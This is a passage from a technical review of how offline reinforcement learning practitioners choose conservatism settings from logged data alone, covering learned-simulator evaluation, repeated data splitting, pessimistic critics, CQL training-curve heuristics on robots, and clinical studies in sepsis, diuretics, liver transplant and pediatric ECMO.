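| Critic differences, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The Hopper errors are in units of return, while those in the last column are fractions of the range between the best and worst policies' returns. Even the best method's average error in that column was 59 percent of the range. All 60 FQE critics may have been inaccurate there, in which case no selection method could have done much better.

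### Candidates that differ only in their coefficient

The guarantees differ in what the method chooses, what the candidates must include, and how quickly the error bound tightens with more data. The last column shows how much more data it takes to halve the part of the bound that comes from limited data.

| Method | Chooses | Candidates must include | Log must cover | Data to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
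| IBES | a critic and its policy | a critic close to Q\* | all candidates and an optimal policy | depends on the regression |
| BVFT | a critic and its policy | a critic close to Q\* | all states and actions | × 16 |
| ModBE | a class of critics | a complete or nearly complete class | all possible policies | × 4 |
| Miyaguchi, 2022 | an FQE setting | a setting close to the true backup | the evaluated policy | × 16 |
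| Duality-based estimator | a critic for one policy | a critic with low Bellman error | the evaluated policy | × 4 |
| Critic differences | a critic for one policy | a critic accurate for that policy | the evaluated policy, plus the condition on products | × 4 |

A sweep over CQL coefficients is unlikely to include a critic close to Q\*, because the penalty moves the critic away from satisfying the Bellman equation. In the tabular theory of CQL, the update converges to a Q that differs from its own Bellman backup by α(π/π_β − 1). Squaring this difference and averaging over the logged actions gives a squared Bellman error of α²D in each state.

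In the earlier two-action example, with a policy that may mix the actions, the Bellman error is 0.0056 for every α of at least 0.025, even though the policy always takes the rarer action at α = 0.025 and takes it only 14.5 percent of the time at α = 0.5. A smaller α gives a lower error, which reaches zero at α = 0. Choosing the α with the lowest Bellman error would therefore turn the penalty off, whether or not the rarer action is better.

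Training a new critic for each finished policy avoids this problem, because the new critic has no penalty. The practitioner could use one of the last three methods in the table to choose an evaluator for each policy, then compare the policies' estimated returns. No policy would have to be close to optimal, although the chosen one could not be better than the best in the sweep. But each policy would need at least one accurate evaluator, and the least conservative policies are the least likely to have one.

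Liu and colleagues' Atari experiment comes closest to testing such a sweep. They trained CQL policies for Breakout and Seaquest with different coefficients and numbers of training steps, using half of a dataset of one million logged transitions for training and the other half for selection. Neither FQE nor IBES consistently did better than choosing at random. On one set of Breakout policies, IBES tended to choose critics from early in training, probably because their values and Bellman errors were still small. The results don't separate the effect of the coefficient from that of training length, but they show that selection can fail even when all candidates come from a conservative algorithm.

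Coverage is a more basic difficulty. The least conservative candidate determines C for the whole sweep. If, in some state, it always takes an action that the behavior policy took once in a thousand visits, and it reaches that state as often as the behavior policy did, C is at least 1,000. If the log never contains the action, C is infinite and the guarantees no longer apply. But if the log covered even this candidate well, the candidate's critic would have few rarely logged actions to overestimate, and the choice of conservatism coefficient would matter much less.

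A practitioner could restore the guarantees by discarding candidates that the log covers poorly. This requires a cutoff for acceptable coverage, which the theorems don't provide, and the cutoff would itself limit how far the chosen policy can depart from the log.

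## Procedures that tune from logged data alone

Someone applying the theorems on policy selection must still decide which candidates the log covers well enough. Several groups have proposed more practical, complete procedures that take a log and a list of settings and produce one trained policy. The most developed procedure tests every candidate in a simulator learned from the log.

### Testing candidates in a learned simulator

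*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) introduced two related methods, SOReL and TOReL. SOReL trains its own policy and predicts that policy's return. TOReL chooses the settings of an existing algorithm, such as ReBRAC or MOPO, so it only has to rank the candidate settings.

Both start by training an ensemble of neural networks on the log. Each network predicts the reward and the next state that follow an action. The networks begin with different random weights and, like SAC-N's critics, tend to disagree where the log has little data. Together they approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over the environments that could have produced the log. TOReL then takes these steps:

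1. Choose the ensemble's own settings by minimizing a measure of prediction quality, the posterior information loss (PIL).
2. Train one policy for each candidate setting of the offline RL algorithm.
3. Run each policy many times in environments simulated by the networks, and take the median of its predicted returns.
4. Keep the setting with the highest median.

The median keeps one wildly optimistic network from deciding the result, as it could with an average.

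The PIL of a policy π is

PIL(π) = E[ KL( true outcomes ‖ predicted outcomes ) ]

averaged over the networks and over the states and actions that π would visit in the real environment. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost by using one probability distribution in place of another. It is zero only when the two are identical. Fellows and colleagues prove that SOReL's ideal policy falls short of the best possible return by at most

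2G × max over π of √( 1 − exp( −PIL(π) / (1 − γ) ) )

where G is the largest difference in return that the task allows. A lower PIL therefore gives a better guarantee, but the bound is too loose to serve as a forecast. At γ = 0.99, a PIL of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.6G, which is more than anyone could lose. Guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of G would take a PIL of about 0.000025.

When the networks predict normal distributions, the PIL is the sum of two terms, each divided by twice the variance of the noise. The first is the squared difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the true average outcome. The second is the variance of the individual networks' predictions around the ensemble's average.

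Suppose a robot's next speed averages 6 and the divisor is 1. If two networks predict 4 and 6, their average is 5, so the error is 1, the variance is 1 and the PIL is 2. If both networks predict 5, the error is still 1 but the variance is 0, so the PIL is 1. The second pair has the better score, even though its variance gives no indication of the error. SOReL therefore also requires the error and the variance to be about equal, as does TOReL when it tunes model-based algorithms.

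SOReL's forecasts were much closer to the true returns than FQE's, with an average error of 120 against 470 on HalfCheetah and 70 against 550 on Hopper. The HalfCheetah figure leaves out the small logs on which error and variance were out of balance. Leaving them out is reasonable because a practitioner could compute that imbalance from the log and choose not to deploy the policy. On Hopper, error and variance were in balance, but the predicted returns stayed widely spread, which is also a warning.

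These experiments tested the choice of policy settings more than the choice of model settings. To save computation, Fellows and colleagues kept the ensemble's settings fixed as the log grew and used the same settings for every simulated robot.

### How well TOReL's predictions matched real returns

Most studies of off-policy evaluation lack a search in which the candidates differ only in their conservatism settings, but TOReL's main test comes close to one. Fellows and colleagues tuned four algorithms on six running-robot logs and two of those algorithms on two robotic-hand logs, for 28 tasks in all. On each task, they measured the correlation between predicted and actual returns across the candidate settings, and counted it as strong if it was above 0.5 and statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

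| Algorithm | Settings varied | Combinations | Strong correlation | Correlation on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | actor and critic coefficients | 56 | 7 of 8 tasks | 0.30 |
| MOReL | disagreement threshold, penalty for crossing it | 24 | 5 of 6 | −0.53 |
| MOPO | λ, length of simulated episodes | 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.02, −0.68 |
| IQL | expectile, temperature | 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

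The total of 18 out of 28 includes one borderline IQL result, a correlation of 0.65 with a listed p-value of 0.05. With nine settings, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at that level.

The ReBRAC row matters most here because only its two conservatism coefficients varied. The search covered the actor coefficient's usual tuning range, which is wide enough to include both too little and too much conservatism. On seven of eight logs, a simulator learned from the log alone could broadly separate good coefficients from bad ones. But this result is based on Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. A few disastrous settings can make the correlation high even if the good settings are ranked randomly.

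On ten of the tasks, Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL with standard off-policy evaluation. TOReL had a strong correlation on six, FQE on four, doubly robust estimation and importance sampling on one each, and Dual DICE, a density-ratio method, on none. The five ReBRAC tasks show where TOReL's lead over FQE comes from:

| ReBRAC task | TOReL | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.90 | 0.66 |
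| Hopper, medium | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Pen, expert | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hammer, expert | 0.30 | 0.11 |

One of the two additional strong correlations comes from Hopper, and the other from the borderline IQL result. On the remaining tasks, the two methods were about equally useful. FQE also used settings from the DOPE benchmark, which may not have suited these tasks. On every log, the policy TOReL selected had a return at least as high as the best policy selected by any of the four evaluators. However, the roughly 2,000 training runs had no repeats, so small differences may be due to chance.

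Online tuning could have matched TOReL in fairly few environment steps on most tasks. With ReBRAC, a bandit search in the environment needed 16,000 steps to match TOReL on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on the hammer task. On Walker2d, it did not match TOReL within the number of steps tested. A full HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so TOReL saved about 16 episodes on that task. Avoiding that many trials matters a great deal when they involve patients, but much less when they involve a robot that can fall over safely.

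### What the other ten tasks imply

Six of the ten tasks without a strong positive correlation involve IQL. These may be the least worrying, because IQL's returns varied little with its settings in earlier sweeps on running-robot and robotic-hand tasks. If all nine settings produce similar policies, a simulator can't easily rank them, but a bad choice also lowers the return very little.

The two clearly negative correlations are more serious, because choosing the setting with the highest prediction tends to yield a poor policy. One was for MOPO on a Walker2d log, where six settings are too few to rule out chance. The other, for MOReL on a different Walker2d log, was statistically significant. Both algorithms train their policies in a learned simulator, and TOReL evaluates the policies in the same simulator, so a policy that exploits an error in it will also score well in the evaluation.

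Yet on nine other tasks, MOPO and MOReL had correlations of at least 0.93. A practitioner who saw only the predicted returns could not directly tell whether a task had such a high correlation.

Limited coverage is a problem for the PIL too. The theorem averages the PIL over everything a policy might visit, but in practice the estimate comes from held-out transitions in the same log, so it measures how well the networks predict situations like those already logged. When a weakly conservative policy reaches situations outside the log, nobody can measure the error, and disagreement between the networks is the only remaining sign of it. But networks can agree on a wrong prediction, as the critics did in the SAC-N experiments.

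Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that limited coverage biases the predicted returns. They expect rising disagreement to reveal the problem, and in such cases they recommend keeping policies close to the logged data, for example with MOPO's reward penalty, but this reintroduces the conservatism coefficient. They also say that, without prior knowledge about the environment, the log must include poor, medium and expert behavior. For three of the six running-robot logs, they ensured this by recording an agent throughout its training.

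The other three running-robot logs came from D4RL, and TOReL achieved a strong correlation on 8 of 12 tasks in each group. Ranking policies may need less coverage than forecasting their returns, because to reject a reckless policy, the simulator only has to predict that it will do badly, not its exact return.

The simulator also used information from outside the log, because its programmers wrote the rules for when an episode ends. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so such a rule could make bad policies easy to recognize even if the log has few falls. This may partly explain why TOReL did so well on Hopper. Someone tuning a treatment policy would have to write a similar rule for when a patient is in danger, or learn one from records in which such cases may be rare.

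With TOReL, a person still has to list the candidate settings, judge whether the logged data is varied enough, and decide how much disagreement is acceptable before deploying a policy.

### Splitting the log more than once

When the log is small, the result may also depend on which episodes happen to fall in the training half. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) address this in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* by repeating the split.

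Suppose a log has 20 episodes, and only two of them reach a valuable goal. We split the log into equal halves, train on one and evaluate on the other. A cautious setting produces a policy that doesn't pursue the goal, and its estimate is always 25. A bolder setting can produce a policy that reaches the goal and earns 100, but only if the training half contains a successful episode. The evaluation half must also contain one for the estimate to reflect that return. Otherwise, the estimate is 0.

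Both successful episodes land in the same half 47 percent of the time, and the procedure then wrongly selects the cautious setting. An 80/20 split raises this chance to 66 percent. Averaging the estimates over five random equal splits reduces the chance of a wrong choice to 16 percent, and averaging over ten reduces it to 4 percent.

Nie and colleagues prove, by constructing an example, that on some problems a single split of the data has a fixed chance of choosing a much worse algorithm, while averaging over more and more splits eventually identifies the best one. The proof doesn't guarantee that averaging will succeed on any particular log.

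Their procedure, Split-Select-Retrain, has three stages:

1. Split the log at random several times, and train and evaluate every combination of algorithm and settings on each split.
2. Select the combination with the highest average estimate.
3. Train it again on the entire log and deploy the resulting policy.

The last stage matters when data are scarce, since a single split would train the final policy on only part of the log. The tests covered eight datasets, including simulated sepsis treatment, a tutoring program and robot control, with up to 540 combinations on one task. Nie and colleagues report that the procedure produced better policies than the alternatives across these fields. On the sepsis task, with 1,000 simulated patients, a single algorithm's return ranged from below −12 to about −3 depending on its settings.

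Retraining on the whole log raises a problem for conservatism coefficients in particular. Under the square-root rule for CQL's α, a coefficient chosen on half the log would be about 1.4 times too large. This error is on the safer side and small compared with the 300-fold range of good values across D4RL logs.

Repeated splitting also can't remove FQE's tendency to overestimate weakly conservative policies, because that bias can affect every split. The user still has to choose the evaluator, and the choice affects how to split the log. Self-normalized importance sampling, for instance, fails if each validation set holds a single episode. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the only weight, so every policy gets that episode's return.

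### Choosing the lowest value estimate

TOReL and most off-policy evaluators favor the setting with the highest predicted return, whereas Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, favor the one with the lowest. Their algorithm, RAMBO, trains a policy in a learned simulator and repeatedly alters the simulator to lower the policy's return. A second loss term keeps the simulator fitted to the logged transitions, so the alterations mostly affect its predictions outside the log. The coefficient λ weights the term that lowers the return, and a larger λ is more conservative.

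To choose settings without trials, Rigter and colleagues compute

average Q-value at the end of training + variance of that average over the last 100 training rounds

and select the setting with the lowest total. The reasoning is that a well-constrained critic gives low and stable values. They chose among three configurations, two with λ = 0.0003 and simulated episodes of 2 or 5 steps, and one with λ = 0 and 5 steps.

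Rigter and colleagues used new seeds to retrain the configurations chosen from logged data alone. These scored a total of 785.5 on twelve running-robot logs. Picking the best configuration for each log by running the policies gave 826.2, about 3 points more per log. On six AntMaze tasks, the totals were 37.8 for the configurations chosen from logged data and 67.0 for those picked by running the policies.

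The individual results vary much more. Each cell gives the score of the configuration the rule selected, followed by the best score among the three, both from the original runs.

| Log | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 / 40.0 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 0.2 / 11.5 |
| Medium | 72.5 / 77.6 | 92.8 / 92.8 | 86.9 / 86.9 |
| Medium-replay | 64.7 / 68.9 | 96.6 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 85.0 |
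| Medium-expert | 78.1 / 93.7 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 68.3 / 68.3 |

On the non-random logs, the rule selected the best configuration every time for Hopper and Walker2d, and the worst every time for HalfCheetah. On all three random logs, it selected the worst configuration, not counting one whose values diverged.

On several Walker2d logs, a bad configuration had estimates in the millions or billions, and the rule excluded it easily. On HalfCheetah, all three configurations were stable, so the rule favored the one with the lowest estimate, which can be low simply because the policy is worse. On the medium-expert log, the configuration with the lowest total, 987, scored 78.1, while those with totals of 1,009 and 1,013 scored 93.7 and 92.9.

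Some of the successes on Hopper seem to be due to luck. On the medium-expert log, two totals of about 343 differed by only 1.3, but the corresponding scores were 83.3 and 36.4.

The same weakness appears in the mazes. Rigter and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward there, so a robot that wanders forever has a value near −100. A very low estimate can therefore mean that the critic correctly predicts failure. In one medium maze, the rule selected a configuration that scored 3.8 when another scored 23.2.

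Even so, the rule was useful overall. Its choices totaled 778 on the running robots, while choosing at random among the configurations that didn't diverge would have totaled about 688 in the same runs. The rule achieved about two thirds of the possible gain, mostly by avoiding collapses. The results support using it to detect diverging values, much like the check on predicted values that Kumar and colleagues used to set CQL's threshold, but not to choose between two stable settings.

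The rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying rewards by ten multiplies the average by ten but the variance by a hundred, which gives stability more weight.

The comparison was not wholly offline either. Rigter and colleagues included λ = 0 because it worked well on some datasets, and in some mazes they generated the simulated episodes with random actions because this performed better. Someone with a new task would have to choose the short list without that information.

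### Simulating an agent that keeps learning

*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned simulator for a related but easier problem. The agent keeps learning after deployment, so the settings only have to help it learn quickly and well. The preprint (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a water treatment plant where engineers have records from human operators and want to set an automatic controller's learning rate before it takes over.

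The procedure builds a simulator, called a calibration model, from the logged data. For each setting, it trains a new agent in the model for a fixed number of steps and records the agent's average return during learning. It then uses the setting with the highest average on the real plant. Transferring a setting instead of a policy reduces the harm from a mistake in the model, because the agent can correct a bad action after trying it, which a fixed policy can't do.

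Zhao and colleagues give three conditions for the approach to work. The model must stay realistic over thousands of simulated steps, so they use a nearest-neighbor method. The settings should mainly affect early learning, because the simulation covers only the start of the agent's lifetime. The model also needs a rule for handling actions that don't appear in the logged data.

The third condition makes the approach hard to use for tuning conservatism. A model that predicts bad outcomes for unfamiliar actions will rank cautious settings higher, and one that predicts good outcomes will rank bold settings higher, so whoever chooses between these assumptions largely chooses the coefficient. Zhao and colleagues note that either assumption can be sensible for an agent that keeps learning, and they expect this choice to remain one of the largest open questions for the method.

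### Algorithms that make the choice matter less

Another option is to design an algorithm for which a wide range of settings is safe. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose one called ATAC. For each policy π, the critic f minimizes

E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β × (Bellman error)

where s and a come from the log and f(s, π) is the value of the action that π would take. The critic therefore looks for the explanation of the data that makes π look worst compared with the logged behavior. The policy then maximizes the first term. A larger β ties the critic more closely to the logged rewards and transitions, which makes it less pessimistic. At β = 0, the critic ignores them, and the result resembles imitation.

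Under idealized conditions, the learned policy does at least as well as the behavior policy for every β ≥ 0. This is because it maximizes a pessimistic estimate of its advantage over the behavior policy. That estimate can't be below zero, since the first term averages zero under any critic when π copies the behavior policy.

The comparison with the log matters even in the earlier two-action example, where the behavior policy takes action 2 a tenth of the time. Suppose action 1 is worth 1.0, but the data are consistent with action 2 being worth either 0.5 or 1.5.

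An algorithm that maximizes the worst-case return always takes action 1 and earns 1.0. If action 2 is worth 1.5, the behavior policy earns 1.05, so this algorithm does worse than the behavior policy. ATAC avoids this by keeping the logged action proportions, because any change could lower the return. If action 2 is worth 0.5, however, ATAC earns 0.95 and the worst-case algorithm does better. ATAC guards against doing worse than the behavior policy, which is a different goal from maximizing the worst-case return.

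The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent the true values, a set of possible policies that includes the behavior policy, and training that finds the best policy for the objective. None of these assumptions holds exactly for neural networks trained on a finite log. Still, on one D4RL task, ATAC outperformed the behavior policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while a version based on the worst-case return did so only for a narrow range of β.

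A user still has to choose β within the safe range, and the guarantee does not determine which value gives the largest improvement. The guarantee is also of little use if a poor policy generated the log. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at β = 0 and gradually raising it in the real environment. This is online tuning, but in theory no trial should perform worse than the system already in use.

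*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) introduced LION, which allows a similar search without retraining. LION trains a single policy that takes the trade-off between imitation and predicted return as an extra input. An operator can start with familiar behavior, gradually allow more departure from it, and stop when the system gets worse or does something unexpected. The operator has to notice this, which is easier when results appear within minutes than when they take months. AutoLION, a later version, automates the search for the trade-off to save the expert's time.

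These methods have not replaced testing in the environment. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (October 2026) compared a new way of improving policies with existing ones, including ReBRAC's. For its offline experiments, it tried combinations of two new settings in each of four environments, kept the best-performing combination for each, and repeated the runs with 20 more seeds. The new seeds reduce the effect of luck on the reported scores, but the choice of settings still depended on the simulator. Bozkurt and colleagues consider it risky to commit to a single policy before any real trials.

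## Robots, clinical records and bus control: tuning where trials are costly

A team with a single robot, a hospital's records or a working bus route can't run dozens of candidate policies to find the best coefficient. In the robotics workflow paper, Kumar and colleagues propose rules for tuning CQL without estimating any policy's return. The rules use quantities that CQL already computes during training, much as supervised learning uses training and validation losses.

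### Overfitting and underfitting in CQL

Kumar and colleagues define overfitting and underfitting by comparing CQL's training objective with the policy's actual return. In both cases the policy performs poorly, but the objective becomes very low when a run overfits and stays high when it underfits. Since nobody can measure the return offline, they look for signs of each problem in the training curves.

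The sign of overfitting is that the critic's average value for logged actions rises and then falls. To see why, suppose that the critic is a table and that the policy always takes the action with the highest value. Let f be the average value over the log. CQL's penalty cancels out of this average, so one round of training changes f by

r̄ − (1 − γ)f + γg

Here r̄ is the average logged reward, and g is the average gap between the highest value in a state and the value of the logged action. Since g can't be negative, f can fall only after f exceeds r̄/(1 − γ), which is roughly the behavior policy's return.

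For example, if γ = 0.9 and r̄ = 0.1, the behavior policy's return is 1. At f = 0.8, the average must rise by at least 0.02. At f = 1.5, it falls only if g is below about 0.056, meaning the logged actions look almost as good as the best alternatives. Kumar and colleagues conclude that when the average starts to fall, the policy has probably already improved on the logged behavior, and more training will pull it back toward imitation. The derivation shows when the average can fall, but it doesn't prove that the policy is best at the peak.

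They therefore recommend choosing a policy from the checkpoints, which are copies saved at regular intervals during training. If the average value rises and then falls, the practitioner should deploy the last checkpoint at the peak, or the next one if the policy learns more slowly than the critic.

A large TD error or CQL penalty term suggests underfitting. To judge what counts as large, one can retrain with a more capable network and see whether the errors shrink. One can also multiply the TD error by the horizon to estimate the value error. In a simulated task with 30 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, TD errors of 1 to 2 implied value errors of 30 to 60, although no two policies could differ by more than 30 in return.

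For overfitting, Kumar and colleagues recommend making the critic less flexible. One option is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Another is a variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to the critic's internal representation of each state and penalizes excess detail in it. For underfitting, they recommend a larger policy network, or a training term called DR3 that discourages the critic from representing consecutive states in similar ways.

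Practitioners adjust α only if regularization or a more capable network fails to fix the problem. If the average value still falls after regularization, α may be too large. If a more capable network doesn't reduce the penalty term, α is too small, and they should raise it until the term ends below zero, which means the critic assigns higher values to logged actions than to the penalized ones.

The rules also work with the version of BRAC that penalizes the critic, provided the tracked values include the behavior penalty. They don't cover BCQ, BEAR or TD3+BC, because the constraints in those methods never enter the Bellman backup, so their critics' values may not follow the same pattern.

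### Results in simulation and on two robots

The simulated tests used a robot arm that learned from camera images and earned a reward only for completing its task, which was either putting an object in a tray or taking one out of a drawer. With logs of 50 or 100 episodes, the average value rose and then fell, and the checkpoint at the peak performed nearly as well as the best one in the run. With 100 episodes, adding the information bottleneck stopped the fall and improved the policies on both tasks. When the tray task involved 10 or more kinds of object, CQL underfit, and a larger network combined with DR3 raised the success rate.

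All of these runs used α = 1, a value from an earlier project. Kumar and colleagues tested their rule for adjusting α in separate simulations, with values from 0 to 50. At α = 0.01, the penalty term stayed near zero even with a more capable network, so the rule correctly indicated a larger α. At α = 50, every checkpoint on the tray task performed badly because CQL had become close to behavior cloning.

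The rule for lowering α is harder to apply. The average value rose and fell at 0.1, 2, 10 and 50, so this pattern alone couldn't distinguish good values from excessive ones. The information bottleneck improved the drawer policies at 0.1 and 2 but not at 10, but the researchers found this by running the policies and measuring their return, which isn't possible when tuning offline. The rules can probably help someone rule out 0.01, and perhaps 50, but they give little help in choosing between 0.1 and 2.

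The tests on real hardware began with a Sawyer robot arm, which had to put a lid on a pot and open a drawer while unrelated objects lay nearby. Each log held 100 demonstrations from an earlier project. Standard CQL failed all 12 trials of each task. Its average value didn't fall during training, but its TD error and penalty term were large, so by the rules it was underfitting. The researchers increased the number of convolutional layers in the policy network from 3 to 9. The new policies succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer, or about 71 percent overall.

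A smaller arm, the WidowX, learned to pick up an object and place it in a tray from 200 episodes of a noisy scripted controller. Here the average value rose and then fell, and the rule selected the checkpoint at epoch 50. The researchers then ran other checkpoints for comparison:

| Checkpoint | CQL | CQL with information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Epoch 75 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
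| Epoch 100 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Epoch 200 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The Sawyer improvement is too large to attribute to chance. Even for the drawer, if both policies were equally good, the new one would get all eight successes less than 0.1 percent of the time. The WidowX evidence is weaker, because if two equally good checkpoints had 11 successes between them, a given one would get at least 7 about 17 percent of the time. The decline to 2 of 9 by epoch 200 is more convincing, as is the steadier performance with the bottleneck from epoch 75 onward.

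These trials support the advice on network capacity and, to a lesser extent, the checkpoint rule. They don't test the advice on α, because α stayed at 1 on both robots. Three tasks are also too few to show how often the rules fail, and the WidowX task closely resembles one of the simulated ones. Kumar and colleagues call the rules heuristic and describe their evidence as case studies. Published cases may also overstate how well offline tuning works, since a laboratory that got 0 out of 12 and never found a remedy would have had less reason to publish.

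### Evaluation on intensive-care records

Clinical researchers can't try a treatment policy on patients just to check its coefficient, so they depend on off-policy evaluation. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can go badly wrong. The study used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

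A standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the log contained many poor outcomes with treatment and almost no data on what happens without it. The algorithm could therefore overestimate the value of minimal treatment, the same extrapolation error that makes a simulated robot fall over.

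Evaluation can fail to catch such a policy. One form of weighted importance sampling ranked never treating anyone above the learned policy, random treatment and the doctors' own decisions, because it counted only patients who had received neither treatment, and those patients had been less ill to begin with.

The underlying problem was that very few of the records could be used to evaluate the learned policy. The test set held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. More conservatism would have had limited benefit, since even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched just 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability, partly because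 more of the records can then be used.

Estimates from a learned model of the patients varied less but were far too optimistic. With the study's rewards of +100 and −100, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 if patients stayed just as long. The model's estimate for the learned policy reached 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

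As a simpler check, some earlier studies plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given, and took low mortality at zero difference as evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues got similar plots for random treatment and for no treatment, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often.

They advise researchers to consider only decisions that the data cover well and policies that resemble what doctors already do. In effect, this sets a minimum level of conservatism based on what researchers can evaluate. A bolder policy might be better, but the records couldn't show that it was. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another study of sepsis treatment, left out statistical off-policy evaluation, arguing that it could give a very high score to a policy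 of withholding treatment from critical patients because the patients who died would receive almost no weight.

### Model selection with simulated patients

Off-policy evaluation looks much better in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021), which used a sepsis simulator where every policy's true value could be calculated. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. At each step, the policy decides whether to give each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, so there are eight possible actions. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on 10,000 episodes of random treatment, evaluated them on another 10,000, and repeated the experiment ten times.

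| Evaluation method | Rank correlation | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | a sequence of critics for every policy |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | one model of the behavior policy |
| Learned patient simulator | 0.66 | one set of models for all policies |
| Doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | those for FQE and importance sampling |
| Value estimates or TD errors from training | below 0.3 | none |

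FQE was the most accurate method but required the most computation, which grows with the number of policies. Tang and Wiens therefore propose selecting in two stages. Weighted importance sampling first reduces the 96 candidates to 24, and FQE then ranks those. The final choice was as good as or slightly better than the one made with FQE alone, and took much less computation. The exception was a validation set of only 500 episodes, where importance sampling was too noisy to make a reliable shortlist.

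The simulator was a favorable test because its validation episodes came from random treatment, which tries every option on every kind of patient. When the episodes came from near-optimal treatment instead, all the methods tended to choose slightly worse policies. Real doctors' decisions are closer to near-optimal treatment than to random treatment, and their records are also harder to use because doctors may act on information that nobody wrote down.

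The study didn't tune a conservatism coefficient either. Its candidates came from fitted Q-iteration, which has no penalty, and differed only in network size, learning rate and training length. Tang and Wiens expect their approach to work for conservatism settings if the evaluator also excludes rarely used treatments, but someone would again have to choose a cutoff for excluding them.

### How recent clinical studies set their coefficients

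Tang and Wiens later joined a project that did choose conservatism settings from patient records alone. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied when to give loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body, using 36,570 hospital stays by patients who needed oxygen soon after admission. Their algorithm combined BCQ's limit on unlikely actions with a separately tuned penalty for entering poorly known situations. They chose both settings by Nie and colleagues' repeated-splitting procedure, with ten splits of the 2015–2018 records and weighted importance sampling as the evaluator.

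They also limited the policy by having it leave the decision to the doctor where no action seemed to make much difference to the outcome, and they chose the threshold for this as another hyperparameter. The final policy sorted patients into 60 states. It deferred to doctors in 36 of them, recommended the doctors' majority choice in 22, and departed from that choice in only 2. Using 2019 records that were not used in training, Lee and colleagues estimated that following the policy would cut mortality from 3.8 to 2.2 percent among patients who passed through those two states. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction was 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

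Importance sampling is more credible here than in the sepsis study because the problem is much smaller. One yes-or-no decision a day for eight days allows 256 treatment sequences, while the sepsis study's 25 options over 13 intervals allow more than 10¹⁸. The researchers also checked that their method reproduced the 6.2 percent death rate observed under the doctors' own decisions, but that check doesn't test the two states where the policy disagrees with doctors. If doctors withheld diuretics in those states for reasons missing from the records, the estimated benefit could be wrong, and only a trial with patients could show whether it is.

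In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026) relied more on clinical judgment. They trained CQL on a US transplant registry to decide when a patient should wait, leave the waiting list or accept a particular liver. They rejected more aggressive models that recommended too many transplants and chose a more conservative one. "Conservative" here means that the model recommends surgery less readily, not that α is large. A larger α would probably also reduce transplant recommendations, because only about one in eight decisions in the held-out records was a transplant.

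The chosen model avoided 73 percent of the actual matches that had ended in graft failure or death, and still assigned livers to 93 percent of the patients whose real transplants had succeeded. But many of its recommended matches have no known outcome. If it assigned a different liver to a patient whose real transplant had succeeded, that still counted as preserving a success. It also found donors for 47 percent of the patients who had died waiting, but nobody knows how those transplants would have turned out.

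Two studies from November 2026 make the trade-off between estimated value and familiar treatment more explicit. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) concerns children on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs. It reports each policy's FQE estimate, how often the policy disagrees with clinicians, and a score that combines the two. Unconstrained learning had high estimated value and high disagreement, imitation had low values of both, and a support-constrained method fell in between. One would expect this pattern whether or not the high estimates are accurate. The combined score also depends on which policies are compared, because it scales both measures by their lowest and highest values. One badly overestimated policy could shrink the scaled value differences among the others so much that disagreement determines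 their order.

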